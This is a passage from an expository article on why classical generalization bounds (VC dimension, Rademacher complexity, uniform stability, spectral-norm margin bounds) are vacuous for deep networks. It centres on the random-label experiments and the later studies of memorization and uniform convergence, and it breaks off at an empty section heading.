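# Vacuous generalization bounds for deep networks, and what their failure did to trust in worst-case arguments

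## What does a generalization bound promise, and in what sense is it a worst-case claim?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from examples will keep working on new ones. Its typical result is a generalization bound, a theorem that, with high probability, the rule does at most a stated amount worse on new data than on the data it was learned from. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published founding results in 1971, and the theory became a standard part of machine learning courses. But the classical bounds are uninformative for deep neural networks. These are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), arranged in layers, and the bounds for them come out as statements like "the error rate is at most 19", which is true of any rule because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The networks still work well on new data, and people often cite this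 mismatch in disputes about how much weight pessimistic theoretical arguments deserve, including arguments about the dangers of AI.

In supervised learning, a program receives examples that pair an input with the right answer, or label, such as a photograph with the word "ship". It then picks a function that fits these examples. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that the learning method could output. For a neural network of a given design, it contains every function that the network can compute under some setting of its parameters. The training error is the fraction of the training examples that the chosen function gets wrong. The test error is the fraction it gets wrong among fresh examples from the same source, and the generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, points out that researchers use "generalization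 error" for both the test error and the gap, which causes much confusion. Classical bounds concern the gap.

The theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one probability distribution and that new examples come from the same distribution. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents these as the subject's basic assumptions. The theorems therefore don't cover a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. The theory assumes very little else. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical side of the field, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) stress that labels need not be a function of the inputs and could be pure noise. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this generality in its definition of a generalization bound for a class. For every distribution,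 every sample size and every tolerated failure probability δ, the bound must limit the gap with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample.

### From one function to a whole class

The simplest bound takes two steps. Start with a single function that someone fixed before looking at any data. On each example it is either right (score 0) or wrong (score 1), so its training error is the average of n independent zeros and ones, like the share of heads in n tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value: the probability that the training error falls below the test error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Set this probability equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

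test error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.0055, or half a percentage point. Seldin cautions that the test error is fixed and the training error is random, so the theorem limits the risk that the sample makes the function look better than it is. It does not remove that risk, since a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row.

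Learning violates the condition that the function be chosen before the sample is seen, because the program uses the sample to choose it. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) notes that the one-function rule is then no longer automatically a guarantee. Seldin explains why with an example in which many archers each take one trial shot, and the one with the best shot goes to the competition. Any poor archer has a small chance of a lucky bull's-eye, so with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit one and win the place.

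The second step pays for this selection. The union bound is the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Suppose that the class H contains a finite number |H| of functions. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each, but with the stricter failure probability δ/|H|. The chances of failure then add up to at most δ, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(|H|/δ), which equals ln|H| + ln(1/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, all functions in the class satisfy at once

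generalization gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Because the inequality covers every function in H, it covers whichever one the program picks, however it picks. A larger H widens the margin only through ln|H|, which grows slowly. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.010 for a choice among a thousand functions and 0.013 for a choice among a million. One can also split δ unevenly, giving a larger share to functions that seem plausible in advance, and the PAC-Bayes bounds build on this idea.

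### A ceiling of 19 on an error rate

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network has 1,649,402 parameters and the training set has 50,000 images. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up 52,780,864 bits, so the class contains at most 2 to the power 52,780,864 functions. The natural logarithm of that number is 52,780,864 × 0.693, or about 36.6 million. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives 366, and the square root of 366 is 19.1. The term for δ doesn't change the rounded result, since at δ = 0.05 it adds only 3 to the 36.6 million.

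The theorem therefore guarantees that the network's test error exceeds its training error by at most 19.1. Zhang and colleagues measured a training error of zero and, with the usual aids to generalization turned off, a test accuracy of 85.75%, so the actual gap is about 0.14. A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what we know without it. Setting the threshold for vacuity at 1 is generous, since blind guessing among ten equally common categories already gives an error of 0.9.

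Adjusting the bound's inputs does not easily make it useful. Bringing the bound on the gap down to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion images (36.6 million divided by 0.02), and even bringing it down to 1 would take 18 million. If each parameter were stored in a single bit, the bound would still be 3.4. The bound also counts too many functions, because many parameter settings compute the same one, but the exponent would have to shrink 366-fold for the bound to fall to 1. That would require describing each function that training might return in about 18 kilobytes, while the network itself occupies 6.6 megabytes.

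Engineers could still certify a network with a test set. CIFAR-10 includes 10,000 test images that are not used in training, so the trained network is a single function fixed before it is evaluated on them. Hoeffding's inequality for one function therefore applies, with a margin of 0.012 at δ = 0.05. Gonon (2026), in *same model, same optimizer*, distinguishes between held-out test sets, which measure the error, and generalization bounds, which researchers want in order to explain why the gap is small. A vacuous bound does not provide that explanation.

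### Classes with infinitely many functions

Counting the functions in a class stops working when the parameters are real numbers, because the class is then infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the patterns of labels that the functions can produce on a sample. On any n inputs, a class of binary classifiers can produce at most 2ⁿ patterns, and functions that produce the same pattern are indistinguishable on those inputs. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

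A simple example is the set of classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line through the origin, labelling points on one side positive and points on the other negative. They shatter some pairs of points, but they can produce at most six of the eight possible labellings of any three points, so their VC dimension is 2. They cannot shatter two points on the same ray from the origin, but the definition requires only one pair that they can shatter. If the line can lie anywhere in the plane, the VC dimension is 3, and in general linear classifiers on d input numbers have VC dimension d + 1.

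Up to the VC dimension, the number of available patterns can double with each new point. Beyond it, the number grows only as a power of n, so a union bound over patterns works. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a standard form of the resulting limit on the gap, with d now standing for the VC dimension: √( (8/n) · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ). With 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.08 for free lines in a plane and 1.5 for a linear classifier that uses the 3,072 raw pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to distinguish two categories. The classical formula can therefore be vacuous even for a very simple model, and deep networks are the extreme case. Bartlett and colleagues report that for networks with piecewise-linear units, the common kind, the largest VC dimension attainable with p parameters in L layers is on the order of pL, up to logarithmic factors. For a network like the small Inception, that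 is in the millions, while the training set has 50,000 examples.

The finite-class bound and the VC bound both establish uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. A class with only two members, "always answer cat" and "always answer dog", has this property after a modest number of examples, because it only requires estimating how common cats and dogs are. Seldin gives a class that lacks it. A university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. After seeing n students, a program can always find an assignment that makes no mistakes on them, but it can only guess about the others, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected test error is at least 1/4.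 The finite-class bound is correct here but too loose to be useful, since it allows a gap of at least 0.83. Uniform convergence would also have to cover the assignment that is right about every student in the sample and wrong about all the rest, although no sensible procedure would return it.

Rademacher complexity measures the same thing by testing how well a class can match random signs. Each training input gets a sign, +1 or −1, by coin toss. The score is the average product of output and sign for the function in the class that agrees best with the signs, so perfect agreement scores 1. The Rademacher complexity is the mean score over many rounds of tossing. A class with only the two constant functions "always +1" and "always −1" scores 0.375 on four inputs and about 0.08 on a hundred. A class that can label the inputs in every possible way scores 1 however many there are. Unlike the VC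 dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the inputs. Bartlett and colleagues give the theorem that the expected largest gap in a class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity and at least half of it, less a term that vanishes as the number of inputs grows. For networks that can fit random labels, the Rademacher complexity stays at 1.

Uniform stability is a property of the learning method, not of the class of functions it chooses from. A method is uniformly stable to degree β if replacing any one training example changes its loss on any input by at most β. The expected gap between its training and test loss is then also at most β. Suppose a method predicts the next number by averaging n past numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance from the true value. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/n, so β = 1/n. The nearest-neighbour rule, which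 gives each new input the label of the closest training example, is not stable, because replacing that example can turn a right answer into a wrong one, no matter how large n is. Zhang and colleagues object that uniform stability takes no account of the labels, so β is the same for a well-posed task and a hopeless one.

### Every data source, every function, every input

People call these results worst-case results, and the phrase can stand for three separate claims of the form "for all".

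The bounds hold whatever distribution produced the examples, even if its labels are random. This generality has a drawback, which Gonon explains. If a model can fit any labels, a bound that ignores the labels must be at least as large as the error of random guessing, even when the labels are clean.

These bounds also hold for every function in the class. The proof limits the generalization gap of the function that training returns by limiting the largest gap of any function that training might have returned. Bartlett and colleagues call this a "crude upper bound", and they add that for classification nobody can improve it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. The bound is therefore no smaller for an algorithm that reliably avoids the functions with large gaps.

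Generalization bounds guarantee nothing about every input, because test error is an average over the source. A classifier with a test error of one in a thousand may be wrong on every photograph of some rare kind, and no VC bound, however tight, rules that out. Even uniform stability, whose definition covers all inputs, leads only to a conclusion about average error. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same distinction when they separate the existence of learning problems on which a method does badly from the existence of adversarial inputs, on which a trained model fails. The bounds are also not worst-case over training samples, since they allow a probability δ of drawing a misleading sample.

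The no-free-lunch theorem limits what a bound can promise if it must cover every data source. The theorem has two main forms. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learning method has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs, 50%, when all two-way classification problems count equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a compact proof that with k possible labels the average error is (k − 1)/k, the same as random guessing. In the other form, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, for each learning method there is some problem on which it probably does badly while another method gets everything right.

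*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the averaged version with an example about breakfast. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing strategies. Every strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is true of both "expect more of the same" and "expect a change".

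The result depends on weighting all histories equally, so it does not prove that learning cannot work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Goldblum and colleagues give evidence that real data are not like this. Nearly all data sets picked uniformly at random are incompressible, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the data could reproduce them, whereas real data sets compress well. Using trained networks as compressors, they compressed the CIFAR-10 labels enough to reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were chosen uniformly at random. The theorem is still true, but it averages over problems that people almost never face. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that it is also compatible with learning theory, whose guarantees are relative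 to a hypothesis class that somebody supplies, and that assumptions about the world enter through the choice of class.

### Where the forecast of overfitting came from

A vacuous upper bound is compatible with any outcome. The small Inception network, with a test error of 0.14, satisfies a bound of "at most 19", and so would a network that got every new image wrong. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that uniform convergence bounds for models that fit their training data perfectly can be "valid but numerically loose". That description is accurate, because no network has ever violated such a bound. Predicting failure requires a lower bound, a theorem showing that a method will make at least a certain number of mistakes on a given kind of data.

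Learning theory does have lower bounds. Bartlett and colleagues state the VC result in two parts. For any distribution, picking the function with the lowest training error gives a test error within a constant times √(d/n) of the best in the class, where d is the VC dimension. Conversely, for every method that picks from the class, there is some distribution on which it falls short of the best by at least another constant times √(d/n). Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, proved an early result of this type for neural networks with one hidden layer and W weights. Any learning method that uses fewer than some constant times W/ε examples will, "for some distributions", fail to reach an error below ε at least a fixed fraction of the time. Without that qualifier, the result would become a rule of thumb that an error of 10% requires examples in proportion to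 ten times the number of weights. By that rule, a network with 1.6 million weights would need roughly 16 million images.

The proofs show what kind of distribution makes learning fail. Seldin's lower bound for classes of infinite VC dimension takes 2n points that the class shatters and labels them at random, so the n labels in the sample give no information about the rest. This is the birthday problem again, and a small version of the no-free-lunch theorem.

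Curve fitting, the textbook example from which generations of students learned about overfitting, also supported the forecast. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients and can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions. If the points are noisy measurements of a smooth trend, the polynomial tends to swing far above and below the trend between them, while a cubic that misses every point slightly predicts much better.

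The bias-variance decomposition splits a model's squared prediction error, averaged over possible training samples, exactly into the squared bias (how far its average prediction lies from the truth), the variance (how much its predictions shift from one training sample to another) and irreducible noise. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) collects the conclusions that standard textbooks drew from it. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook describes "very flexible models having low bias and high variance", and others state as a general rule that variance rises with flexibility. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that this does not follow, because the decomposition is an identity that does not require one term to rise when another falls. There is clear evidence of a tradeoff for many older methods, but it does not settle how neural networks behave.

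Theorists often treated the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. Bartlett and colleagues recall that heavily overparameterized models, those with more parameters than training examples, lie outside the reach of uniform convergence "and therefore should not be expected to generalize well" on the classical view. This inference needs a further premise, that the data people actually meet resemble the bad distributions in the lower-bound proofs, or at least that large models overfit real data as high-degree polynomials overfit ten noisy points. That premise was an empirical guess that had real support from small models but that no theorem established.

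## What did the random-label experiments show?

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested whether large networks overfit real data by training networks of increasing size and measuring their test error. The networks had one hidden layer, meaning one layer of computing units between the input and the output. They were trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero on 50,000 images, with only 3,520 weights (the parameters on the network's connections). The test error kept falling as more units were added, although on the classical account they could only give the network more room to overfit. It did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens at 455 units.

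Neyshabur and colleagues then tried to provoke overfitting by giving random labels to 5% of the images in small training sets of 2,000, but the test error still fell as the networks grew past the size needed to fit all the training data. They proposed that the training procedure favors simple solutions, perhaps ones with small weights, and called this implicit regularization. They believed that the vast majority of the perfect fits available to a large network "would horribly overfit" and that training avoids them, but they did not measure how many would overfit.

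### Training on scrambled labels

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues adapted the randomization test from statistics, in which a researcher scrambles the link between two variables and checks whether a result survives. They gave each training image a random label, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled "airplane". They then trained the same network with the same settings on the true labels and on the random ones. No rule learned from the random labels can help with new images, so the resulting test accuracy on CIFAR-10 has to be near 10%, the rate of blind guessing. It seemed likely that training on random labels would stall, or at least slow down a great deal.

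The researchers also scrambled the images. One version rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which destroys the shapes but keeps the information. Another rearranged each image differently. A third replaced the images with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the real data. The networks were the small Inception, a small version of AlexNet (another image-recognition network), and plain fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with the usual aids to generalization turned off.

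| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

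Small Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy on true labels with random cropping and weight decay, but the random-label run used neither, so the fair comparison is the 85.75% it reached without them. The plain fully connected networks fit the random labels about as well as Inception did, yet when trained on true labels they classified only about half of the test images correctly. They have about as many parameters as Inception, so parameter count doesn't predict the generalization gap even on true labels.

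Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for the scrambled data as for the original data. The networks took longer to start fitting the scrambled data, then fitted it quickly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay written about ten years later, puts the slowdown at a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. Images of pure noise were easier to memorize than natural images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same category, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

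The effect also held on ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. The full-size Inception V3 network, trained without explicit regularization, fit the random labels of 95.20% of these images, about 1.22 million. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When trained on the true labels, also without explicit regularization, the same network reached 59.80% test accuracy.

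Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only some of the labels randomized still fitted every training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. A network could therefore memorize the random labels and still learn the patterns that remained in the correct ones.

### Turning the regularizers off

Theorists usually answered the worry about large classes by pointing to regularization, the use of extra techniques that favour simpler models. These techniques, they argued, confine training to a manageable part of the class. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without three of them. Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout blanks out random parts of a layer's output during training.

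Regularization improved test accuracy modestly on CIFAR-10. Cropping and weight decay together took AlexNet from 76.07% to 81.22%, and weight decay took the three-layer network from 52.39% to 53.35%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none of them. Removing all three nearly doubled the error rate, so regularization matters in practice. Still, a network that picks the right one of 1,000 categories about 60% of the time is generalizing without it.

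Regularization also did not reliably prevent memorization. Inception V3 still learned 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on. Small Inception and the plain networks fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly despite weight decay, but weight decay did prevent AlexNet from fitting them. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, improved test accuracy by only three or four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalization gap.

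### Storing any labels in 2n + d weights

A theorem in the same paper shows that, for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorize any set of labels.

The proof constructs a network with n hidden units, using a direction along which the n inputs project to different points x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Unit j computes max(x − bⱼ, 0), where b₁ lies below x₁ and each later threshold bⱼ lies between xⱼ₋₁ and xⱼ. The first input then activates only unit 1, the second activates units 1 and 2, and so on. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' values. The first output weight is set so that the first input gets its label. The second is then set so that the second input gets its label, which doesn't change the output for the first input because unit 2 is zero there. The remaining weights are set the same way, in order.

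Suppose that three inputs project to 1, 2 and 3 along the chosen direction, that their labels are 1, 0 and 1, and that the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first input gives 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second gives 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third gives 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. For n inputs in d dimensions, the network needs d numbers for the direction, n for the thresholds and n for the output weights, or 2n + d in total.

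The theorem needs 103,072 weights for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. That is a sixteenth of the number in small Inception. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. The evidence that ordinary training finds such weights comes from the experiments.

### What the comparison rules out

The two small Inception runs used the same images, number of examples, architecture, training procedure and settings. Only the labels differed, and the generalization gap was 0.14 with the true labels and 0.90 with random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that a quantity with the same value on natural and randomized data "could not possibly be a good measure" of generalization.

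A bound that ignores the labels must also hold for the run with scrambled labels, so it cannot fall below 0.90 for either run. Even a sharper proof cannot lower it to 0.14.

The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, and a few successful fits to random labels are strong evidence that the class is rich. A class that could produce only one labelling in a million would have had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting a random one. For a task with two categories, even a class that limited would have a VC dimension of at least about half the sample size, and the classical VC formula then gives a limit of about 3 on the gap. Counting only distinct functions doesn't help either. The CIFAR-10 training set can be labelled in 10 to the power 50,000 ways, and a class that can produce one in a million of them contains enough distinct functions to keep the finite-class bound at 1.07 or more.

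Rademacher complexity depends on the training images but not on their labels, and the random-label experiment comes close to measuring it directly. Because the networks fit random labels almost perfectly, their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1, which makes the generalization bound based on it trivial.

Uniform stability caps the expected gap between training and test error with a number, β, that must hold for every possible data set, including those with scrambled labels. The gap on scrambled labels is 0.90, so β must be at least about that large, which makes the bound useless for the true labels. Hardt and Recht, two members of the team, had earlier used uniform stability to derive a bound for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters a little after each small batch of examples. Zhang and colleagues describe that analysis as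 rather pessimistic, since it allowed only very few passes over the data. Weaker notions of stability take the data into account, but researchers have found them hard to use.

A natural way to fix the bounds is to count only the functions that training can reach, rather than every function the architecture can express. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) defines the effective capacity of a learning algorithm as the set of functions it would return when trained on some data set. Those data sets include randomly labelled ones, so the set still contains the networks that memorized noise and is too large to give a useful bound.

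The argument does not apply to quantities that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training returned. For example, the learned weights could be small after training on true labels and large after training on random ones. Zhang and colleagues allow for this when they qualify their claim about VC dimension with "unless we further restrict the network". The experiments also do not explain why Inception predicts so much better than a plain network of similar size trained on the same data.

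Without other knowledge, training accuracy is also not evidence of how well a network will do on new examples. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, ask what one can deduce from a network's training performance about its performance on new examples, and interpret the 2016 result as showing that the answer could be "nothing at all". Engineers who train on photographs with sensible labels also know that similar networks have worked on similar data, but they know this from experience, not from a theorem.

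### Reviewers, critics and a change of wording

Zhang and colleagues submitted the paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers gave it scores of 10, 9 and 10 and the summary review called it "groundbreaking". Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, wrote in the public discussion that the results were "completely unsurprising" and that he was shocked to see a reviewer think otherwise. The paper won one of three best-paper awards and drew more comments than any other submission that year. Its main curves have no error bars, but the differences in the table are far too large for that to matter.

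Specialists had reason to dispute the paper's novelty. At a Simons Institute programme on machine learning theory in Berkeley in spring 2017, they objected to the paper and especially to its title. They pointed out that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, can have high Rademacher complexity and still predict well, and that theorists had long ago developed explanations for this. Neyshabur and colleagues had also shown that network size is a poor measure of capacity. The conference version of the paper added a citation of their work and called it "thought-provoking".

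The critics were right that the phenomenon was older than the paper, but the controlled comparison was new. In it, standard image networks, trained in the standard way, fit over a million random labels without any adjustment. Support vector machines also limit the conclusion. Theorists could explain why they predict well even though they use a rich class of functions, so a rich class doesn't rule out an explanation.

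Zhang and colleagues softened their claim over time. In the first version, from November 2016, they wrote in both the introduction and the discussion of implications that their findings "rule out" the traditional measures as explanations. By February 2017 the discussion said that the findings "pose a challenge" to several traditional approaches, while the introduction still ruled out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability by name. The 2021 republication kept "pose a challenge" and replaced the list of names with "several standard generalization bounds". "Rule out" is accurate for measures that ignore the labels when researchers apply them to everything a network can express, but it would be too strong for the same measures applied to a smaller class chosen using the data.

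### Patterns before noise

Zhang and colleagues also ended their first version by suggesting that successful networks "may very well make use of massive memorization" on the real tasks they solve, but they dropped this from later versions. David Krueger and others replied to the suggestion within months in a workshop paper, *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, and several of them joined Arpit and colleagues in a longer study.

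Arpit and colleagues defined memorization as what networks do when trained on noise, and checked whether networks do the same on real data. In one experiment they trained a network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time, as one would expect if it had learned patterns that fit some examples better than others. With noise in place of images, the examples' error rates differed no more than chance would predict. With real images and random labels, the result fell in between, which suggests that networks use some shared patterns even then.

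They also mixed random labels into real data and found that accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as it fitted the wrong labels. The network had learned the simple regularities first and memorized the exceptions afterwards. In another test they measured how strongly each training example influenced later training. A minority of examples mattered a lot on real data, while nearly all did on noise. This test used only 1,000 shrunken images of digits and a network with two layers of 16 units, so it is weaker evidence about large networks.

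Arpit and colleagues also found that well-tuned regularization, dropout in particular, can hinder memorization of noise without harming generalization on real data. This qualifies the earlier result that networks do not need regularizers to generalize.

Memorizing noise does not erase what a network has learned about its inputs. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a classifier built from the directions that each category occupies in a network's internal layers. In networks trained on corrupted labels, this classifier recovered useful information about the true categories. The paper also tests how well networks trained on true labels support storing arbitrary new ones. Networks with high test accuracy mostly supported this less well than less accurate networks did, and the paper hypothesizes that generalizing well inhibits memorization.

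Research on language models has mostly examined a different kind of memorization, the ability to reproduce training text word for word. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which investigates how memorization and generalization coexist in language models, reviews this work. One study it covers found that verbatim recall is spread over many pieces of the text and relies on the model's general language ability, so it does not work like a lookup table. Another found that a model's performance on new examples closely follows its training performance on examples it has not yet memorized, and *Reason to Rote* reports similar observations. These findings are consistent with the results from image networks, but the studies used text with real regularities and did not repeat the test with fully scrambled labels.

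Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, returned to that test to see what memorizing networks do with new images. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, all on the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On new images they grew increasingly confident but disagreed with one another, and the labels they gave any one image were spread evenly over the ten categories. Twenty networks trained on the true labels agreed closely on both the training images and new ones.

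Attri and Guth's timings confirm the modest slowdown from random labels reported in 2016. They fitted a formula to the number of passes over the data that a network needs to reach 95% training accuracy. For all 50,000 images, it gives about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones, three times as many. For only 3,125 images, both numbers are higher, at roughly 34 and 59. The network thus needed fewer passes to learn each random label when it had more of them to learn, and the same was true for images of random pixels. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite, that the time to fit noise rises substantially with the size of the data set. The two teams used different networks and training settings, and the effect disappeared for random pixels when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data. They have not identified the mechanism.

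## Could uniform convergence be repaired by looking only at the networks that training finds?

The random-label experiments did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, because those weights may differ between true and scrambled labels. Theorists therefore tried applying uniform convergence to smaller classes of networks, such as those with small weights, those that classify their training examples by a wide margin, or those whose weights stay close to their starting values.

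### Small weights and wide margins

Linear classifiers were the model for this repair, because their generalization depends on the size of their weights and on their margin, not on how many weights they have. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, extended the idea to fully connected networks with L layers of at most h units each. The units are ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. With probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples, every setting of the weights satisfies, up to a constant in front of the root,

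test error ≤ margin error + √( ( B² · L² h ln(Lh) · P² · S + ln(Ln/δ) ) / (γ² n) ).

The network gives each category a score, and the margin on an example is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the others. The margin error is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less. Increasing γ shrinks the second term but raises the margin error.

B is the length of the longest input vector. P is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, so P limits how much the network can amplify a small change in its input. S adds up, over the layers, the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to the spectral norm. A layer's squared ratio is 1 if its matrix stretches only one direction and h if it stretches h directions equally, so S measures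 roughly how many directions the layers use. The factor L²h ln(Lh) depends only on the network's size.

Doubling the weights of one layer doubles P and every score, so all margins double while no prediction changes. The bound depends on the ratio P/γ, which stays the same.

The proof adds random noise to the weights. If the noise is unlikely to move any score by more than a quarter of γ, the network's good performance does not depend on precise weights, and its bound is lower.

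P is the weak point because it can grow exponentially with depth. With a spectral norm of 1.1 in each layer, P is 1.6 for five layers and 117 for fifty. With a spectral norm of 2, it is 32 and about 10¹⁵. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) reports that most norm-based bounds still depend on such a product. The formula does not give a small value even in the most favourable case. If BP/γ equals 1 and every layer uses a single direction, so that S = L, the root for five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples is about 1.5 before the constant and the logarithms, which raise it further.

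*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proved a related bound with the same product and the same division by the margin. Its correction factor measures how far the weights are from reference weights fixed in advance, such as all zeros. Apart from logarithms, the bound has no separate factor for the number of units or layers. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro acknowledge that the improved version of this bound is strictly better than their own.

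Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also tested whether their measure depends on the labels. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, without regularization. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, but kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed that growth. The normalized margins were much wider for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and random labels narrowed them on both. CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, looked about as difficult as CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's large test error on it. The measure distinguishes real labels from random ones, which VC dimension cannot do. The evidence concerns only how the measure ranks cases, because the bound itself remained far too large to guarantee anything.

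### More data, larger bounds

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter asked how such bounds change as the training set grows. A bound that is off by a large constant factor might still explain generalization if it fell at the same rate as the test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST with a batch size of 1. They stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that runs on different amounts of data were comparable. The test error fell as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. The weights' distance from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. As a result, both the Neyshabur bound and the Bartlett bound grew at least as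 fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data therefore cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by at least 60%. The older bounds based on counting parameters are enormous, but they fall as n^−0.5.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to repair the bounds. They replaced the margin that 99% of examples reach with the median margin, which counts half the training examples as errors, and the bounds still grew as n^0.48. Measuring distance from some better centre than the initial weights does not help either, because the region that training can reach widens with more data. Two networks that started from the same weights and trained on separate samples ended up further apart the more data they had.

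Whether the bounds grow with the number of training examples n depends on the training settings. With 32 examples per update, the bounds fell as n^−0.23, while the test error fell as n^−0.44. For a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were nearly flat. At a fixed sample of 16,384 images, smaller batches, which make training noisier, raised the bounds about a hundredfold while slightly lowering the test error.

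### One classifier and a mirrored data set

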